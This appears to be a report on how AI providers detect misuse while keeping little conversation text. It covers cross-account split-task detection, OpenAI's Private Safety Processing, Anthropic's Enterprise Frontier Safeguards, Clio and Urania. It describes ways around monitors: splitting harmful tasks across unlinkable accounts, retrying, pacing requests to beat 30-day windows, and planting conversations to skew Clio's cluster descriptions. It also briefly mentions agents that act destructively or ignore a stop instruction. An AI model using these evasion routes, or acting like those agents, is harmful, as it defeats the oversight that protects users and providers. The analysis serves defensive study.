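Sun and colleagues show that no amount of stored text fully solves the problem of split tasks. Three accounts might each ask for one part of a harmful program. They could belong to three programmers who have never met, or to one attacker who combines the answers on a laptop. The provider receives exactly the same requests either way, so any monitor that relies on those requests has to treat the programmers and the attacker alike.

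Recognising harmless users lets a provider stop attacks while refusing fewer harmless requests. Stopping every attack in the researchers' set of 91 programming tasks would mean refusing 17.5% of harmless requests for the same pieces of code if each harmless user also arrived through a new account, but only 0.8% if harmless users returned through accounts the provider recognised. This advantage disappears if attackers can retry. With refusals of harmless requests limited to 1%, 37% of attacks succeeded when attackers had two attempts at each piece of code, and 92% when they had sixteen.

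The eight practical monitors they tested, including one adapted from the grouping system above, did much worse than this ideal. Each had to keep refusals below 1% for harmless requests resembling parts of an attack and below 0.5% for unrelated ones. In the main test, the best monitor that stayed within both limits still let 97.6% of attacks succeed at the first attempt. The tasks were synthetic, and the researchers assumed that attackers could get as many unlinkable accounts as they wanted, which may be expensive.

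Khilar examined a more favourable case, in which a campaign to copy a model sends many similar questions through 50 accounts. The detector used only embeddings to find groups of accounts whose subjects shifted in the same direction. On 17 weeks of real ChatGPT conversations not used in its design, it caught simple campaigns in 86–100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In an earlier test, monitors that examined each account separately caught almost none.

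However, the 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of all accounts in the test. When they made up 2.5% or less, no detector achieved useful detection with few false alarms. A campaign that grew slowly could also distort the detector's baseline for normal traffic. One version of the detector flagged harmless groups running a standard set of test questions in about 80% of weeks, as often as it flagged real copying.

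When a campaign uses many accounts, the provider's main problem is not knowing which accounts belong together. Keeping everyone's text for longer helps only indirectly, by letting the provider look for similarities in what people write. Sun and colleagues recommend reliable ways to link accounts, or measures that make it harder to create new accounts and try repeatedly.

### How little a provider has to keep

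A monitor could keep even less than Magnet does, for example only one risk score per message. Corll (2026), in *Peak + Accumulation*, points out that averaging these scores is a mistake, because the average doesn't grow with the number of suspicious messages. Twenty messages that each score 0.3 have the same average as one message that scores 0.3. A better record would include the highest score and some kind of running total.

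Other researchers derive a few numbers from the model's activations. Kulkarni (2026), in *Latent Adversarial Detection*, raised detection from 76.2% to 93.8% on synthetic data by using five numbers that describe how far the activations move during a conversation. Such results need checking, because a classifier's accuracy can come from accidental patterns in how researchers built the data. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, got near-perfect detection from similar features, then found that differences in conversation length largely explained the result.

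The same doubt applies to an experiment that some people cite as evidence that providers can delete the text. It is known through two summaries, DeepHub IMBA's *Can Prompt Injection Be Detected Without Storing Conversation Logs?* and Data Party THU's *Can LLM Attack Detection Work Without Storing Any Conversation Text?* Neither names the original researchers or gives the number of conversations. The system calculated 28 numerical features from each exchange and then destroyed the text. Seventeen features, such as a score for role-play, required reading the text once. The other 11 described only behaviour, such as retries, growth in message length and session structure. The F1 score was 0.982 with all 28 features and 0.968 with only the 11 behavioural ones.

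Data Party THU concludes that the system can detect about 98.5% of attacks without storing dialogue, but that number is the ratio of the F1 scores of the system's two versions, not a detection rate. Both versions deleted the text, so the 1.4-point gap between their scores measures the gain from reading the text once, not the gain from keeping it.

The choice of attacks also favoured a behaviour monitor. A small language model generated all the conversations, in five categories of attack and three of harmless use. Three of the attack categories were retrying repeatedly after refusals, filling up the model's context, and making abnormal chains of tool calls. These produce unusual counts almost by definition. The other two were role-play jailbreaks and prompt injection. The summaries contain no mention of tasks split over separate conversations or accounts, stolen credentials, or attackers who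 tried to behave like normal users. The experiment is some evidence that counters can catch clumsy attacks within a session, but it doesn't test the cases for which providers say they need memory.

What a provider has to keep therefore depends on the misuse it wants to catch:

| What the provider keeps | What it can detect | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Full text | Everything below, and attacks that nobody had thought of when the user wrote the text | Everything the user wrote |
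| Summaries or selected messages | Split tasks, if the important parts survive the selection | The most sensitive passages, including harmless ones that look suspicious |
| Embeddings | Similar requests across accounts | The subject, and sometimes much of the wording |
| Bits for attack components | Split tasks that experts have described in advance | Which parts of which attacks a user seems to have obtained |
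| Risk scores | Repeated or growing suspicion | That software distrusts a user, but not why |
| Counters | Retries, sudden changes in use, some stolen credentials | When and how much someone uses the service |

When a provider learns of a new kind of attack, it can search old conversations for it if it has kept the full text. It can't do this with a stored bit or score, which records only the result of an earlier check. Keeping only these short records also makes mistakes harder to correct, because a user who wants to contest a high risk score has little evidence if the provider has deleted the conversation that produced it.

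### Numbers that still describe people

Deleting the text doesn't make the remaining record anonymous. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A risk score attached to an account meets that definition, and so does a bit recording that the account's owner obtained part of a phishing kit. Replacing the name with a pseudonym doesn't change this if the provider can still link the pseudonym to the account, which it must do to warn or ban the user.

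Embeddings can reveal the text they were made from. An embedding is a list of numbers, and similar texts have similar embeddings. Someone who has a stored embedding and the model that made it can therefore guess a text, compare its embedding with the stored one, and improve the guess step by step. In *BinaryShield*, Gill, Isak and Dressman (2025) cite several studies in which attackers reconstructed the original text from embeddings, and conclude that Microsoft's services could not safely share embeddings with each other.

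Their alternative is a fingerprint. The software removes names and other identifying details from a suspicious prompt, calculates its embedding, and keeps only whether each number is positive or negative. It then flips some of the resulting bits at random. It keeps each bit unchanged with probability

*e*^α / (*e*^α + 1),

so a smaller α means more noise and more privacy. At α = 2, about 88% of the bits stay as they were. In tests at the scale of a large company, the fingerprints matched related attacks with 79.2% accuracy, or 93% of what the researchers achieved without privacy protection. The mathematical guarantee applies to each bit separately, though. One prompt determines hundreds of bits, so the guarantee for the whole prompt is much weaker.

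Even counters and timings can reveal what a conversation is about. *Whisper Leak* (2025) describes an attack by someone who can observe encrypted traffic between users and a chat service but can't decrypt it. The attack used only the size and timing of data packets, yet for many of the 28 models tested it could pick out conversations on a chosen topic, even when only one conversation in 10,000 was about that topic. A provider that deletes the text but logs the length and timing of each piece of a response would keep much the same information.

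## Automated review of records the customer holds

Any record that lets software link requests also reveals something about the person who sent them, so it matters who holds the record. In the second half of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic each introduced a system that leaves the text in a business customer's own cloud storage. The provider's software scans the text for misuse without the provider's employees reading it.

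### How two rivals arrived at similar designs

Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Mythos-class models* sets out the 30-day rule that took effect on June 9. The rule covered Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5 and any later "Covered Model", regardless of which company's cloud the customer used. A Covered Model is one so much more capable than its predecessors that misuse would be more dangerous. The rule changed nothing for consumers, whose chats Anthropic already kept for safety purposes. Organisations with ZDR agreements had to give up ZDR wherever they used the new models, or stay with older ones.

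Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* gives the company's reasons. Anthropic had seen attempted misuse ranging from fraud to cyberattacks in which agents acted destructively on their own. Some cases involved credentials stolen from business customers. Anthropic also argued that it needed stored text to catch attacks spread over many sessions and accounts, and said it did not want the data for training.

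Many businesses declined to use Fable 5 under these terms. The ARC Prize Foundation, which tests models on questions it keeps secret, would not run its verified tests because Anthropic would have stored the questions. In an August risk report, quoted in *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, Anthropic acknowledged that the rule would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention". It also expected to lose business if its rivals did not adopt a similar rule.

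OpenAI did not follow Anthropic, though in its August 19 announcement it agreed about the danger. It described attackers who probe safeguards repeatedly, coordinate several accounts or disguise an attack as routine research, and agents that carry on after a user has told them to stop. But it argued that letting a provider keep sensitive content would conflict with many organisations' security obligations and their promises to the people they serve. Private Safety Processing (PSP) was its way to look for patterns while still offering ZDR.

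Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, thought Anthropic and OpenAI were closer than they appeared. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), he says they disagree about how much raw text a provider needs in addition to its warning signals. Anthropic wanted enough text to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to hold the case and the provider only the alert.

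Anthropic took much the same position within two weeks, announcing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS) on September 1. It had designed EFS with more than 100 customers, including members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of the largest American banks. These members had spent months on the design, according to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*, so EFS was not simply a reply to OpenAI's preview. Anthropic said that customers generally understood why it wanted to store data, but that many, especially in regulated industries, found it hard to use a model on those terms.

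But the 30-day rule is still the default. Anthropic's *Covered Models* applies it to six models, including Claude Fable 5.2, released on November 9. Eligible customers can use the three Fable models with ZDR until they move to EFS. This temporary arrangement covers their own internal business applications, though some companies that build products on Claude may extend it to their business customers. Anthropic can withdraw it, for instance in response to misuse.

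Neither replacement is available to every customer. *Anthropic's Claude Misuse Beta* (Abdullahi, 2026) reports that EFS opened to eligible customers as a public beta on November 23. It works on Anthropic's own platform and through Amazon and Google, and support for Microsoft's cloud is planned. OpenAI began introducing PSP in phases on September 22, and its developer documentation now lists it as an option for approved customers.

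### Private Safety Processing, step by step

OpenAI has published an implementation guide for customers, which the consultancy Convective summarises in Convective's *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*. Together with OpenAI's announcement, it gives the following sequence:

1. The customer sets up storage in its own Amazon S3 or Microsoft Azure account. Its settings must not delete safety records before 30 days have passed.
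2. The model answers a request, and OpenAI's existing filters check the exchange. The system makes a record only if a safety classifier refers the exchange for further review or a sampling policy selects it.
3. The system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's storage, with an expiry date 30 days later.
4. OpenAI keeps an index and a reference to where the record is, but no copy of the text.
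5. An automated reviewer looks for patterns across related exchanges. To compare their contents, it must retrieve the records and decrypt them. If the customer has turned on its own encryption keys, OpenAI's key cannot decrypt a record by itself.
6. When the reviewer finds a risk, OpenAI receives a safety signal consisting of a category and a severity. The customer receives the full alert.

OpenAI then uses the signal to decide whether to act against the account. Its staff do not get the text of exchanges, even flagged ones, unless the customer chooses to share it. The exception for possible CSAM images still applies.

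The second step limits how much text the system stores, but it also limits what the system can detect. Suppose an attacker splits a task into *k* parts so innocent that the classifier refers none of them. The reviewer then depends on the sample. If the policy independently selects a share *q* of exchanges, the chance that at least two parts end up in storage is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k* − *kq*(1 − *q*)^(*k* − 1).

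For a task in five parts, that is about 8% if the policy samples one exchange in ten, and about 0.1% if it samples one in a hundred (both rates are invented). Sampling is therefore more useful for estimating what the classifier misses than for catching a particular attacker.

How well PSP catches split tasks depends mostly on how readily its classifier refers exchanges. Like the probe in Anthropic's two-stage filter, the classifier can refer far more exchanges than a filter could reasonably block, because a referral doesn't interrupt the user. But the more it refers, the more ordinary conversations go into the customer's storage.

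The 30-day limit creates another gap, because someone who asks for one part every five weeks never has two parts in storage at the same time. That pace is slow for a cyberattack, but it may be fast enough for someone developing a weapon.

### OpenAI's other two arrangements

OpenAI's developer documentation defines three arrangements. Two are called PSP and differ in who holds the text. The third, Safety Retention, allows OpenAI employees to read some of the text.

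Under ZDR with PSP, the text stays in storage that the customer controls. Under Private Retention with PSP, which OpenAI used to call "Eyes Off", the text goes into encrypted logs on infrastructure that OpenAI manages, and OpenAI's staff may not review it unless the law requires them to. In its August announcement, OpenAI promised that customers would control the keys to text it stores. The definition in its documentation mentions encryption but not who holds the keys, and refers readers to an appendix of OpenAI's technical white paper for more.

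Safety Retention offers less privacy. It applies when OpenAI uses its right to withdraw ZDR from a customer over severe risks. OpenAI may then keep whatever its classifiers flag as a possible violation, and its employees may read it. The rest of the customer's traffic is unaffected.

OpenAI can also move a customer from ZDR to Private Retention by giving advance written notice, and the documentation does not limit this to cases of severe risk. OpenAI could therefore hold some text from a customer that chose ZDR to prevent this. The customer would still have the promise that no employee will read the text, but would lose the protection against court orders that comes from OpenAI holding nothing.

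### Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, step by step

EFS stores more than PSP does. Anthropic describes automated systems that analyse a "rolling window" of traffic, meaning a customer's most recent use, with old records dropping out as new ones come in. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* gives the window as 30 days, the same as in the June rule. The Stack, a technology news site, reported instead that customers would store the data under their own retention policies.

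The records go to the customer's own cloud account. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep copies after the transfer. The customer decides who may open the records, logs access to them and can encrypt them with its own keys. Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud company for storing, reading and moving the data.

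The software searches the window for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyberattacks or biological weapons, and signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. It also looks for agents exceeding their instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database. When it finds something, it creates a "Safety Case", which contains neither prompts nor responses. The customer's security team collects the case from its storage or through an API, looks up the relevant conversations and reports back to Anthropic.

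Who runs the software depends on where the customer buys access. For customers of Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company operates the safeguards, and the data never leaves its systems. The customer then has to trust Anthropic to have designed the software well and Amazon or Google to run it properly.

When Anthropic announced EFS, it described customer-owned storage, customer-managed keys and fully automated review as separate options that each customer has to turn on. An organisation that says it uses EFS may therefore have only some of these protections.

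| | ZDR with PSP | EFS |
|---|---|---|
| Status in early December 2026 | In phased rollout | In public beta |
| Text stored | Exchanges that a classifier refers or a sample includes | A rolling window of traffic |
| Storage | Customer's Amazon or Azure account | Customer's Amazon or Google account, with Azure planned |
| Keys | Customer can require its own key as well as OpenAI's | Customer can use its own keys |
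| Who sees flags | OpenAI sees category and severity; customer sees the full alert | Customer gets a Safety Case without the text |
| Who investigates | Customer, which may share text with OpenAI | Customer, which reports back to Anthropic |
| Remaining exceptions | Possible CSAM images; OpenAI can move a customer to one of its other arrangements | Customer must turn on each protection |

Neither company reported in its announcement how many attacks its system catches or how often it flags harmless work. The research on cross-request detection gives some reason to expect such systems to help, but doesn't show how well these two perform.

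### Software that can still read the text

Both companies' promises cover access by people. Convective points out that OpenAI keeps customers' content from its "personnel" but still processes it with automated systems. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* makes the same criticism of both companies. Software that the provider wrote has to decrypt stored text to scan it, wherever the text is kept.

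Encryption with the customer's keys still prevents a thief who copies the stored files from reading them, and a curious employee of the provider from browsing them. A customer that loses confidence in the provider can also withdraw its key. The reviewer can then read nothing more, but the customer would presumably lose access to the models that require monitoring.

The keys do not limit what the reviewing program does with text it has decrypted. A program that reports only a category and a severity today could report a summary, or whole sentences, after an update. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, lists software updates as an open problem in a talk on such systems. In *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Tetali argues that technical measures, including sealed hardware that can prove which program it is running, can give stronger guarantees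 than a company's policy alone.

The provider's model has already processed the same text to answer it, so PSP and EFS add a second pass by a different program, up to several weeks later. Under ordinary ZDR, an intruder in the provider's systems could get only the requests that passed through during the break-in. With stored records, someone who took over the reviewing software might also be able to read earlier requests.

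### What a customer can check

Gogia considers the design entirely feasible because security teams have worked with derived signals instead of raw data for a generation. Gogia thinks the difficulty is verification.

A customer can check some of the provider's promises. The records are in the customer's own account, so it can see what the system has stored and confirm that old records have expired. With its own keys and access logs, it should also be able to see when the reviewer opened a record, and a reviewer that suddenly decrypted every record every hour would stand out.

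But those logs would not show what the program concluded or what it sent out. The customer also can't directly confirm that the provider keeps no second copy, because the provider handles the text unencrypted when it answers the request. For these points the customer has to rely on the contract or an outside inspection. In early September neither company had published an independent audit of its design or disclosed its specific criteria for calling something unsafe or a cyberattack. A customer that doesn't know the criteria can't easily tell if the provider has widened them.

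At that time, technical details of both systems were scarce. OpenAI has since published its white paper and the implementation guide, which answer some of the questions about storage and keys. Readers still can't confirm from a company's own documents that the running system matches them.

### When the customer is the suspect

Having customers investigate their own flags works well when the customer is the victim. A bank has a strong reason to find out who stole its credentials, which employee is preparing a fraud or why an agent is breaking into a database. It also knows things the provider doesn't, such as whether it hired someone to test its defences.

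Anthropic says customers asked for this. A person who reviews a flag can confirm misuse or dismiss a false alarm, but many businesses work under strict rules about who may see privileged legal material, non-public financial information or reports on drug safety. These customers wanted their own staff, who already had the training and clearance, to do the reviewing.

The arrangement fails if the people who receive the flag are responsible for the misuse. A criminal group could set up a company to buy access, or the owner of a small firm could be both its head of security and the attacker. Such a customer would learn from the flag that the system had detected something, and could then tell the provider that the activity was legitimate research.

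The companies partly address this problem. Both limit these arrangements to eligible customers, and OpenAI requires prior approval, which makes it harder for a criminal to qualify. The filters that check each request also run on everyone's traffic, so a dishonest customer can't get help making a weapon simply by asking.

Another advantage of PSP is that OpenAI receives the category and severity without relying on the customer's honesty. It can close an account after repeated severe alerts even if the customer insists that nothing is wrong. The index should also help OpenAI notice if a customer has deleted a record early. In the published descriptions of EFS, by contrast, the flag goes to the customer, who then reports back. Anthropic says its enforcement systems still apply to customers using the temporary ZDR arrangement, but it doesn't explain in its EFS announcement what happens if a customer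 ignores a flag or lies about it.

OpenAI's last resort is Safety Retention, which lets employees read flagged text from a customer it suspects. However, OpenAI has promised to notify the customer in writing first, which would give a guilty customer time to stop. The customer would also still hold the earlier evidence. Safety Retention may therefore be enough to end the misuse, but it is a poor way to find out what happened. Anyone who wants to know what the attackers obtained would probably need a court order against the customer.

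### Patterns across several customers

Both companies mention attackers who use more than one account, but they do not explain in their announcements whether the software can compare different customers' accounts. The design makes this difficult because each customer's text is stored separately, possibly under separate keys. A bank is also unlikely to accept a system that reads its records alongside a competitor's.

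Suppose someone steals credentials from five companies and sends one part of a task through each. Each company's reviewer sees only one innocent-looking part. The monitor that Brown, Bhargav and colleagues built could group the parts because it had the embeddings of every account's requests in one place. Signals that contain only a category and a severity are much less informative. OpenAI might notice that several customers had alerts in the same category in the same week, but only if the separate parts had looked suspicious enough to trigger alerts.

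EFS divides the evidence further when Amazon and Google run the safeguards inside their own systems. If an attacker moved from one cloud to the other, each company might hold only part of the pattern.

A provider could reduce this problem by collecting short fingerprints of suspicious prompts from all its customers, similar to what Gill and colleagues proposed for Microsoft's services. The provider would have to persuade customers that the fingerprints reveal very little. Requiring approval for business accounts also helps, because an attacker can't open thousands of approved accounts, as the people who copied Claude did with fraudulent ones. But approval doesn't stop attackers who steal credentials from approved customers.

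### False alarms and appeals

When a provider's employees review flags, the provider does the work of finding its filters' mistakes. PSP and EFS pass that work to the customer. Gogia says that zero retention moves the burden of forensic investigation rather than removing it. If a system flagged one exchange in 2,000, a company that sent a million requests a month would have 500 flags to check. A large bank has a department for this, but a start-up may have nobody to do it.

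An alert can also be wrong. OpenAI may restrict an account based on the alert's category and severity, but it has no text with which to check whether its software made a mistake. The customer can look up the conversation and explain it, but to convince OpenAI it may have to share the text it chose ZDR to protect. A law firm might be unable to share that text without breaking its duty to a client.

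OpenAI presents this sharing as voluntary, and it is probably a reasonable choice for most customers, since they can share one conversation instead of everything. But it leaves the customers with the strictest duties of confidentiality with the weakest means of appeal. Tetali's talk also lists appeals among the unsolved challenges. An independent reviewer bound by professional secrecy might help, but neither company's announcement provides for one.

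Anthropic has also given up one use of stored text. It introduced the June rule partly to find new jailbreaks and reduce false alarms, but Pogorelec reports that it doesn't use EFS records to train models or classifiers. Anthropic can't use the wrong flags that customers' security teams discover to correct the system unless customers send in examples.

### What employees and ordinary users get

The customer in these arrangements is an organisation, and the people who write the prompts are its employees or the users of a product it has built on the model. For them, PSP and EFS change who holds the text and who may read it. A company that previously kept no record of its staff's conversations with an AI model may now have to store up to a month of them, and its own security team opens the ones that the software flags. Some employees might prefer that a stranger at Anthropic, rather than a colleague,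 read their conversations.

Stored records can also be sought in lawsuits. When a court ordered OpenAI to preserve chat logs in The New York Times's lawsuit, OpenAI said that ZDR customers were unaffected because it had never kept their data. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies* notes that neither company has addressed whether a court could reach logs on a customer's servers in a suit against the AI company. If the customer were sued, the other side would have an obvious reason to request those logs.

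People who use ChatGPT or Claude through personal accounts get neither system. The Next Web reported that PSP does not change the data settings for ChatGPT's Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Someone who uses Fable 5.2 through a personal Claude subscription uses the same model as a bank with EFS, but Anthropic holds the conversation. Businesses without an approved exemption are in a similar position.

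In a September 2025 post on teen safety, freedom and privacy, OpenAI told consumers that it was developing security features to keep their data private even from its own employees. Automated systems would still look for serious misuse, and employees might review the worst cases, such as threats to someone's life or a potential massive cybersecurity incident.

The business systems can't be extended to these users unchanged. Most people have no security team and no cloud storage account with their own encryption keys. More importantly, a private user is also the customer, so a system that sends flags to the customer for investigation would send them to the person suspected of misuse. Private Retention with PSP comes closer to something consumers could use, because OpenAI stores the text and its software reviews it. OpenAI would still have to decide how to handle a serious alert when only the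 suspected user can share the conversation.

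## Studying use in aggregate without reading single conversations

PSP and EFS look for particular accounts that may be involved in misuse. A provider also needs to know what kinds of misuse occur on its service, including kinds for which nobody has built a filter. Because this information is about groups, software can produce it by summarising many conversations together, and staff may not need to read any of them.

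### How Clio sorts conversations

Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe the system that Anthropic built for this purpose and has since renamed Anthropic Insights. Clio takes a random sample of conversations and works in five steps:

1. A small model reads each conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user asked for and in which language. The answers are called facets. The model's instructions are to leave out names, places and other identifying details.
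2. Clio turns one facet, usually the user's request, into an embedding. An algorithm called k-means then places a chosen number of centres among the embeddings, assigns each conversation to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the average of its conversations, and repeats. The result is a set of clusters of similar conversations.
3. Clio drops clusters that contain too few conversations or too few accounts.
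4. A larger model reads a sample of the facets in each remaining cluster, along with some from neighbouring clusters for contrast. It writes a title and a two-sentence description, again without private details.
5. Another model audits each description on a scale from 1 (identifies a person) to 5 (identifies nobody), and Clio removes those that score below 3.

Analysts see the titles, descriptions and sizes of the clusters, but no conversations. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49 at 2024 prices, so a provider can afford to do this often.

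To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 known topics. Given the list of topics, Clio put 94% of the conversations under the right one, while random guessing would have got 5% right. The evidence is weaker for harmful topics, which matter most for safety. On a similar set of conversations about them, Clio got 84% right. The researchers think this is partly because Claude was reluctant to write about such topics, which made the test conversations worse.

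They tested privacy by running the auditor on 5,000 real conversations. About 10% of the original conversations contained details that could identify a person or a small group. That fell to about 1.5% after the first step, and none of the final descriptions contained such details. The auditor judged 98% of 1,237 test examples correctly. But it also produced the other three figures, so they are only as accurate as its judgement of what identifies someone.

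Anthropic sets a minimum cluster size so that no description covers just one person or a handful. Willison reported a goal of at least 1,000 users per cluster. But a minimum doesn't hide everything. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) gives the example of a cluster of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% medium. Anyone can work out that the remaining conversation showed high frustration, even if the system withholds that number. Anthropic plans to raise its minimums substantially in future studies, which will protect users better but also hide smaller groups of offenders.

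### What the clusters revealed

Clio helped Anthropic find several cases of coordinated abuse. In one, many accounts asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but staff investigated the accounts, concluded that they belonged to a spam operation, and banned them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play from many accounts that all used the same complicated prompt. Simple text matching would have missed several of these campaigns because their wording varied. Anthropic doesn't disclose how many clusters Clio makes, since attackers could use the number to estimate how large a campaign can grow before it forms its own cluster.

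Clio also exposed mistakes in Anthropic's filters. For each cluster, the researchers compared Claude's average harm score with the share of conversations the filters had flagged. The two usually agreed (the correlation was 0.71), so the clusters where they disagreed were worth examining. The filters had wrongly flagged requests for help with CVs, programming questions related to security, and combat statistics for the game Dungeons & Dragons. They had often missed translations of sexually explicit text, and they flagged only 60% of the conversations in a cluster about extremely violent and sexual novels.

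Operators of filters that store nothing don't learn which attacks got through, because attackers don't report their successes. Clio partly solves this problem, but it needs stored conversations and finds only filter mistakes that affect many of them. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't useful for finding a single case of extreme misuse. If one person got help with a weapon, Clio would probably group that conversation with other chemistry questions and miss it.

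Clusters are also a poor measure of how common misuse is. The model that names them is prompted to slightly prefer names that clearly describe harmful behaviour. Anthropic warns that the names therefore tend to overstate harm, and that two runs on the same data will produce different clusters. It recommends counting with a classifier that has fixed categories, and using clusters to understand what each category contains.

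### From a cluster back to an account

Anthropic could ban those accounts only because it runs a second version of Clio for safety work. This version keeps small clusters and doesn't audit the descriptions, and a small number of authorised staff can see its results and link them to individual accounts. In *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, Anthropic promises that employees get no access to raw conversations when they use Clio for research or to study how people use its products, but that promise doesn't cover the safety version.

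Anthropic says its Trust and Safety team looks through clusters of conversations for likely violations, such as a cluster about misleading fundraising emails for political campaigns. If a cluster looks suspicious, designated employees may read conversations from it. Anthropic doesn't automatically penalise accounts based on a cluster.

Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected new kinds of misuse. Before the 2024 US elections, Claude picked out conversations even loosely related to American politics or voting, and Clio grouped them into clusters. Much of what the team reviewed was harmless, such as explanations of the political system. Some clusters led to further runs, limited reading by staff and, in some cases, the removal of accounts, mostly for writing campaign material.

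The privacy results for research don't carry over to safety work, because the final descriptions were free of private details only after all the safeguards had run, and the safety version lacks two of them. The main protection for users there is the restriction on who may look. Clio can still greatly reduce how much staff read by directing them to a few suspicious clusters, but those clusters will include some innocent conversations. In the researchers' manual check, about 3% of conversations didn't clearly belong in their cluster, which would be about 30 in a cluster of 1,000.

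The boundary between the two versions matters more now that outsiders use the research version. In 2026 Anthropic let groups at Stanford, Oxford and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, each study about 250,000 conversations through Clio without seeing any of them. When such a study reveals violations, Anthropic passes the aggregated data to its Safeguards team. The team gets a description of the misuse but no list of accounts, though it could presumably search for the same pattern with the safety version.

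### Testing the layers together

Anthropic accepts that any one of Clio's safeguards can fail, but expects them to work in combination. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested this on their own copy of Clio, using invented medical conversations mixed with 1,000 real ones from a public collection. Their attacker knows the target's age, gender and one symptom, and wants to learn the target's illness. The attacker plants conversations that resemble the target's, so that Clio puts them in the same cluster, and uses the planted conversations to manipulate the cluster's description.

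With Claude models running the copy, the attacker identified the illness in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for guessing from the known facts. When the attacker answered only if a description named an illness, every answer was right. The minimum cluster size didn't prevent the attack, because the attacker added enough of their own conversations to reach it. Annamalai and colleagues argue that the same method could get around the minimum of 100 users that OpenAI applied in a study of ChatGPT use, although they didn't test it.

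The auditor also failed, flagging none of the 163 descriptions that revealed an illness across four model families. It gave more than half of them the top score, on the grounds that they contained no names or locations and that age and gender were common details. Its earlier result of 98% came from a test with inserted details such as names and addresses, which are easier to recognise.

Anthropic considers the attack possible but impractical, because attackers don't know in advance when a study will run and their conversations would have to be selected at random. Indeed, if a study sampled one conversation in 1,000, an attacker who needed 49 planted conversations in the sample would have to plant about 49,000, and the target's conversation would have only a 0.1% chance of being included. Even without that obstacle, the attack on Claude models succeeded for only 2% of targets when the copy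 processed 100,000 conversations.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that an outside researcher, or someone who knows one, might know a study's design beforehand. They add that a 2026 audit by Imperial College London, which failed to identify any users, didn't cover planted conversations. Clio's research output is probably safe for almost everyone as long as the attack remains expensive.

### A limit on what one conversation can change

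Differential privacy offers a guarantee that doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is. Suppose *M* is a procedure that takes a set of conversations and produces a report, partly at random. Let *x* and *x′* be two sets that differ by one conversation, and let *E* be any group of possible reports. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such *x*, *x′* and *E*,

Pr[*M*(*x*) ∈ *E*] ≤ *e*^ε · Pr[*M*(*x′*) ∈ *E*] + δ.

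Adding or removing one conversation can multiply the probability of any result by at most *e*^ε and then add at most a tiny amount, δ. A smaller ε means more privacy.

This limit also prevents the report from exposing an offender. Suppose a provider wants an alarm to ring when the data include a certain user's only conversation, a request for help with a weapon. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, an alarm that rings 1% of the time without that conversation can ring at most *e* × 1%, or about 2.7%, of the time with it. The provider would miss the offender more than 97% of the time.

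Making the alarm more sensitive doesn't solve the problem, because the limit also applies to how often it stays silent. An alarm that caught the offender 95% of the time would stay silent 5% of the time. Without the offender's conversation, it could stay silent at most *e* × 5%, or about 14%, of the time, so it would ring at least 86% of the time when there was nothing to find.

Differential privacy protects a large campaign much less than a single conversation. Adding *n* conversations can change the probability of a given report by a factor of up to *e*^(*n*ε), so a report can reveal a spam operation that produced 10,000 of them. This can help the provider decide which filters and rules it needs, but the report won't identify the accounts. To ban them, the provider has to go back to the conversations or use cross-request detection, and the privacy guarantee covers neither.

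### Google's framework

Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, applied this idea to chatbot conversations at Google. Their system resembles Clio but adds noise, meaning random changes, wherever a result could depend too much on one conversation:

1. The system turns a short summary of each conversation into an embedding. A private version of k-means produces cluster centres, and the system never releases a list of which conversations belong to each.
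2. It counts the conversations nearest to each centre, adds noise to the count, and skips clusters whose noisy count is too low.
3. For a sample of conversations in each remaining cluster, a model picks up to five keywords from a fixed list. The system counts the keywords and adds noise to those counts.
4. A model writes the cluster's description from the most common keywords alone.

The noise in the third step is a random whole number *z*, with probability proportional to *e*^(−ε|*z*|/5), where ε is the value for this step. One conversation can change at most five counts, each by one. Each change alters the probability of a given noisy count by a factor of at most *e*^(ε/5), so five changes alter the probability of a given set of noisy counts by a factor of at most *e*^ε, as the definition requires. The ε values of all the steps add up to the system's total.

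The model in the fourth step can't weaken the guarantee, because it works only from results that are already private. Knop and Liu (2025), in *A differentially private framework for gaining insights into AI chatbot use*, contrast this with Clio, whose protection depends on how well a model removes private details. Urania's final model doesn't receive any conversations, so a planted instruction can't make it reveal one.

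To test the protection in practice, Liu and colleagues put one sensitive conversation among 99 ordinary ones in half of 200 runs, then tried to tell from the descriptions whether it was there. The AUC was 0.53 for Urania and 0.58 for a simplified, non-private imitation of Clio, where 0.5 is no better than guessing. This is weak evidence for Knop and Liu's claim that Urania's protection is "significantly stronger". With 200 runs, chance alone typically moves an AUC by about 0.04, and the attack was simple and hardly worked against either system.

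Annamalai and colleagues provide better evidence. When they tested their attack on Urania with ε = 25, 15% to 51% of the attacker's confident answers were right, depending on the models, compared with 100% against Clio. With ε = 50, the attacker was again always right for one family of models. Peter Kairouz, one of the three researchers, also helped develop Urania, but the comparison agrees with what the theory predicts.

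### The price of noise

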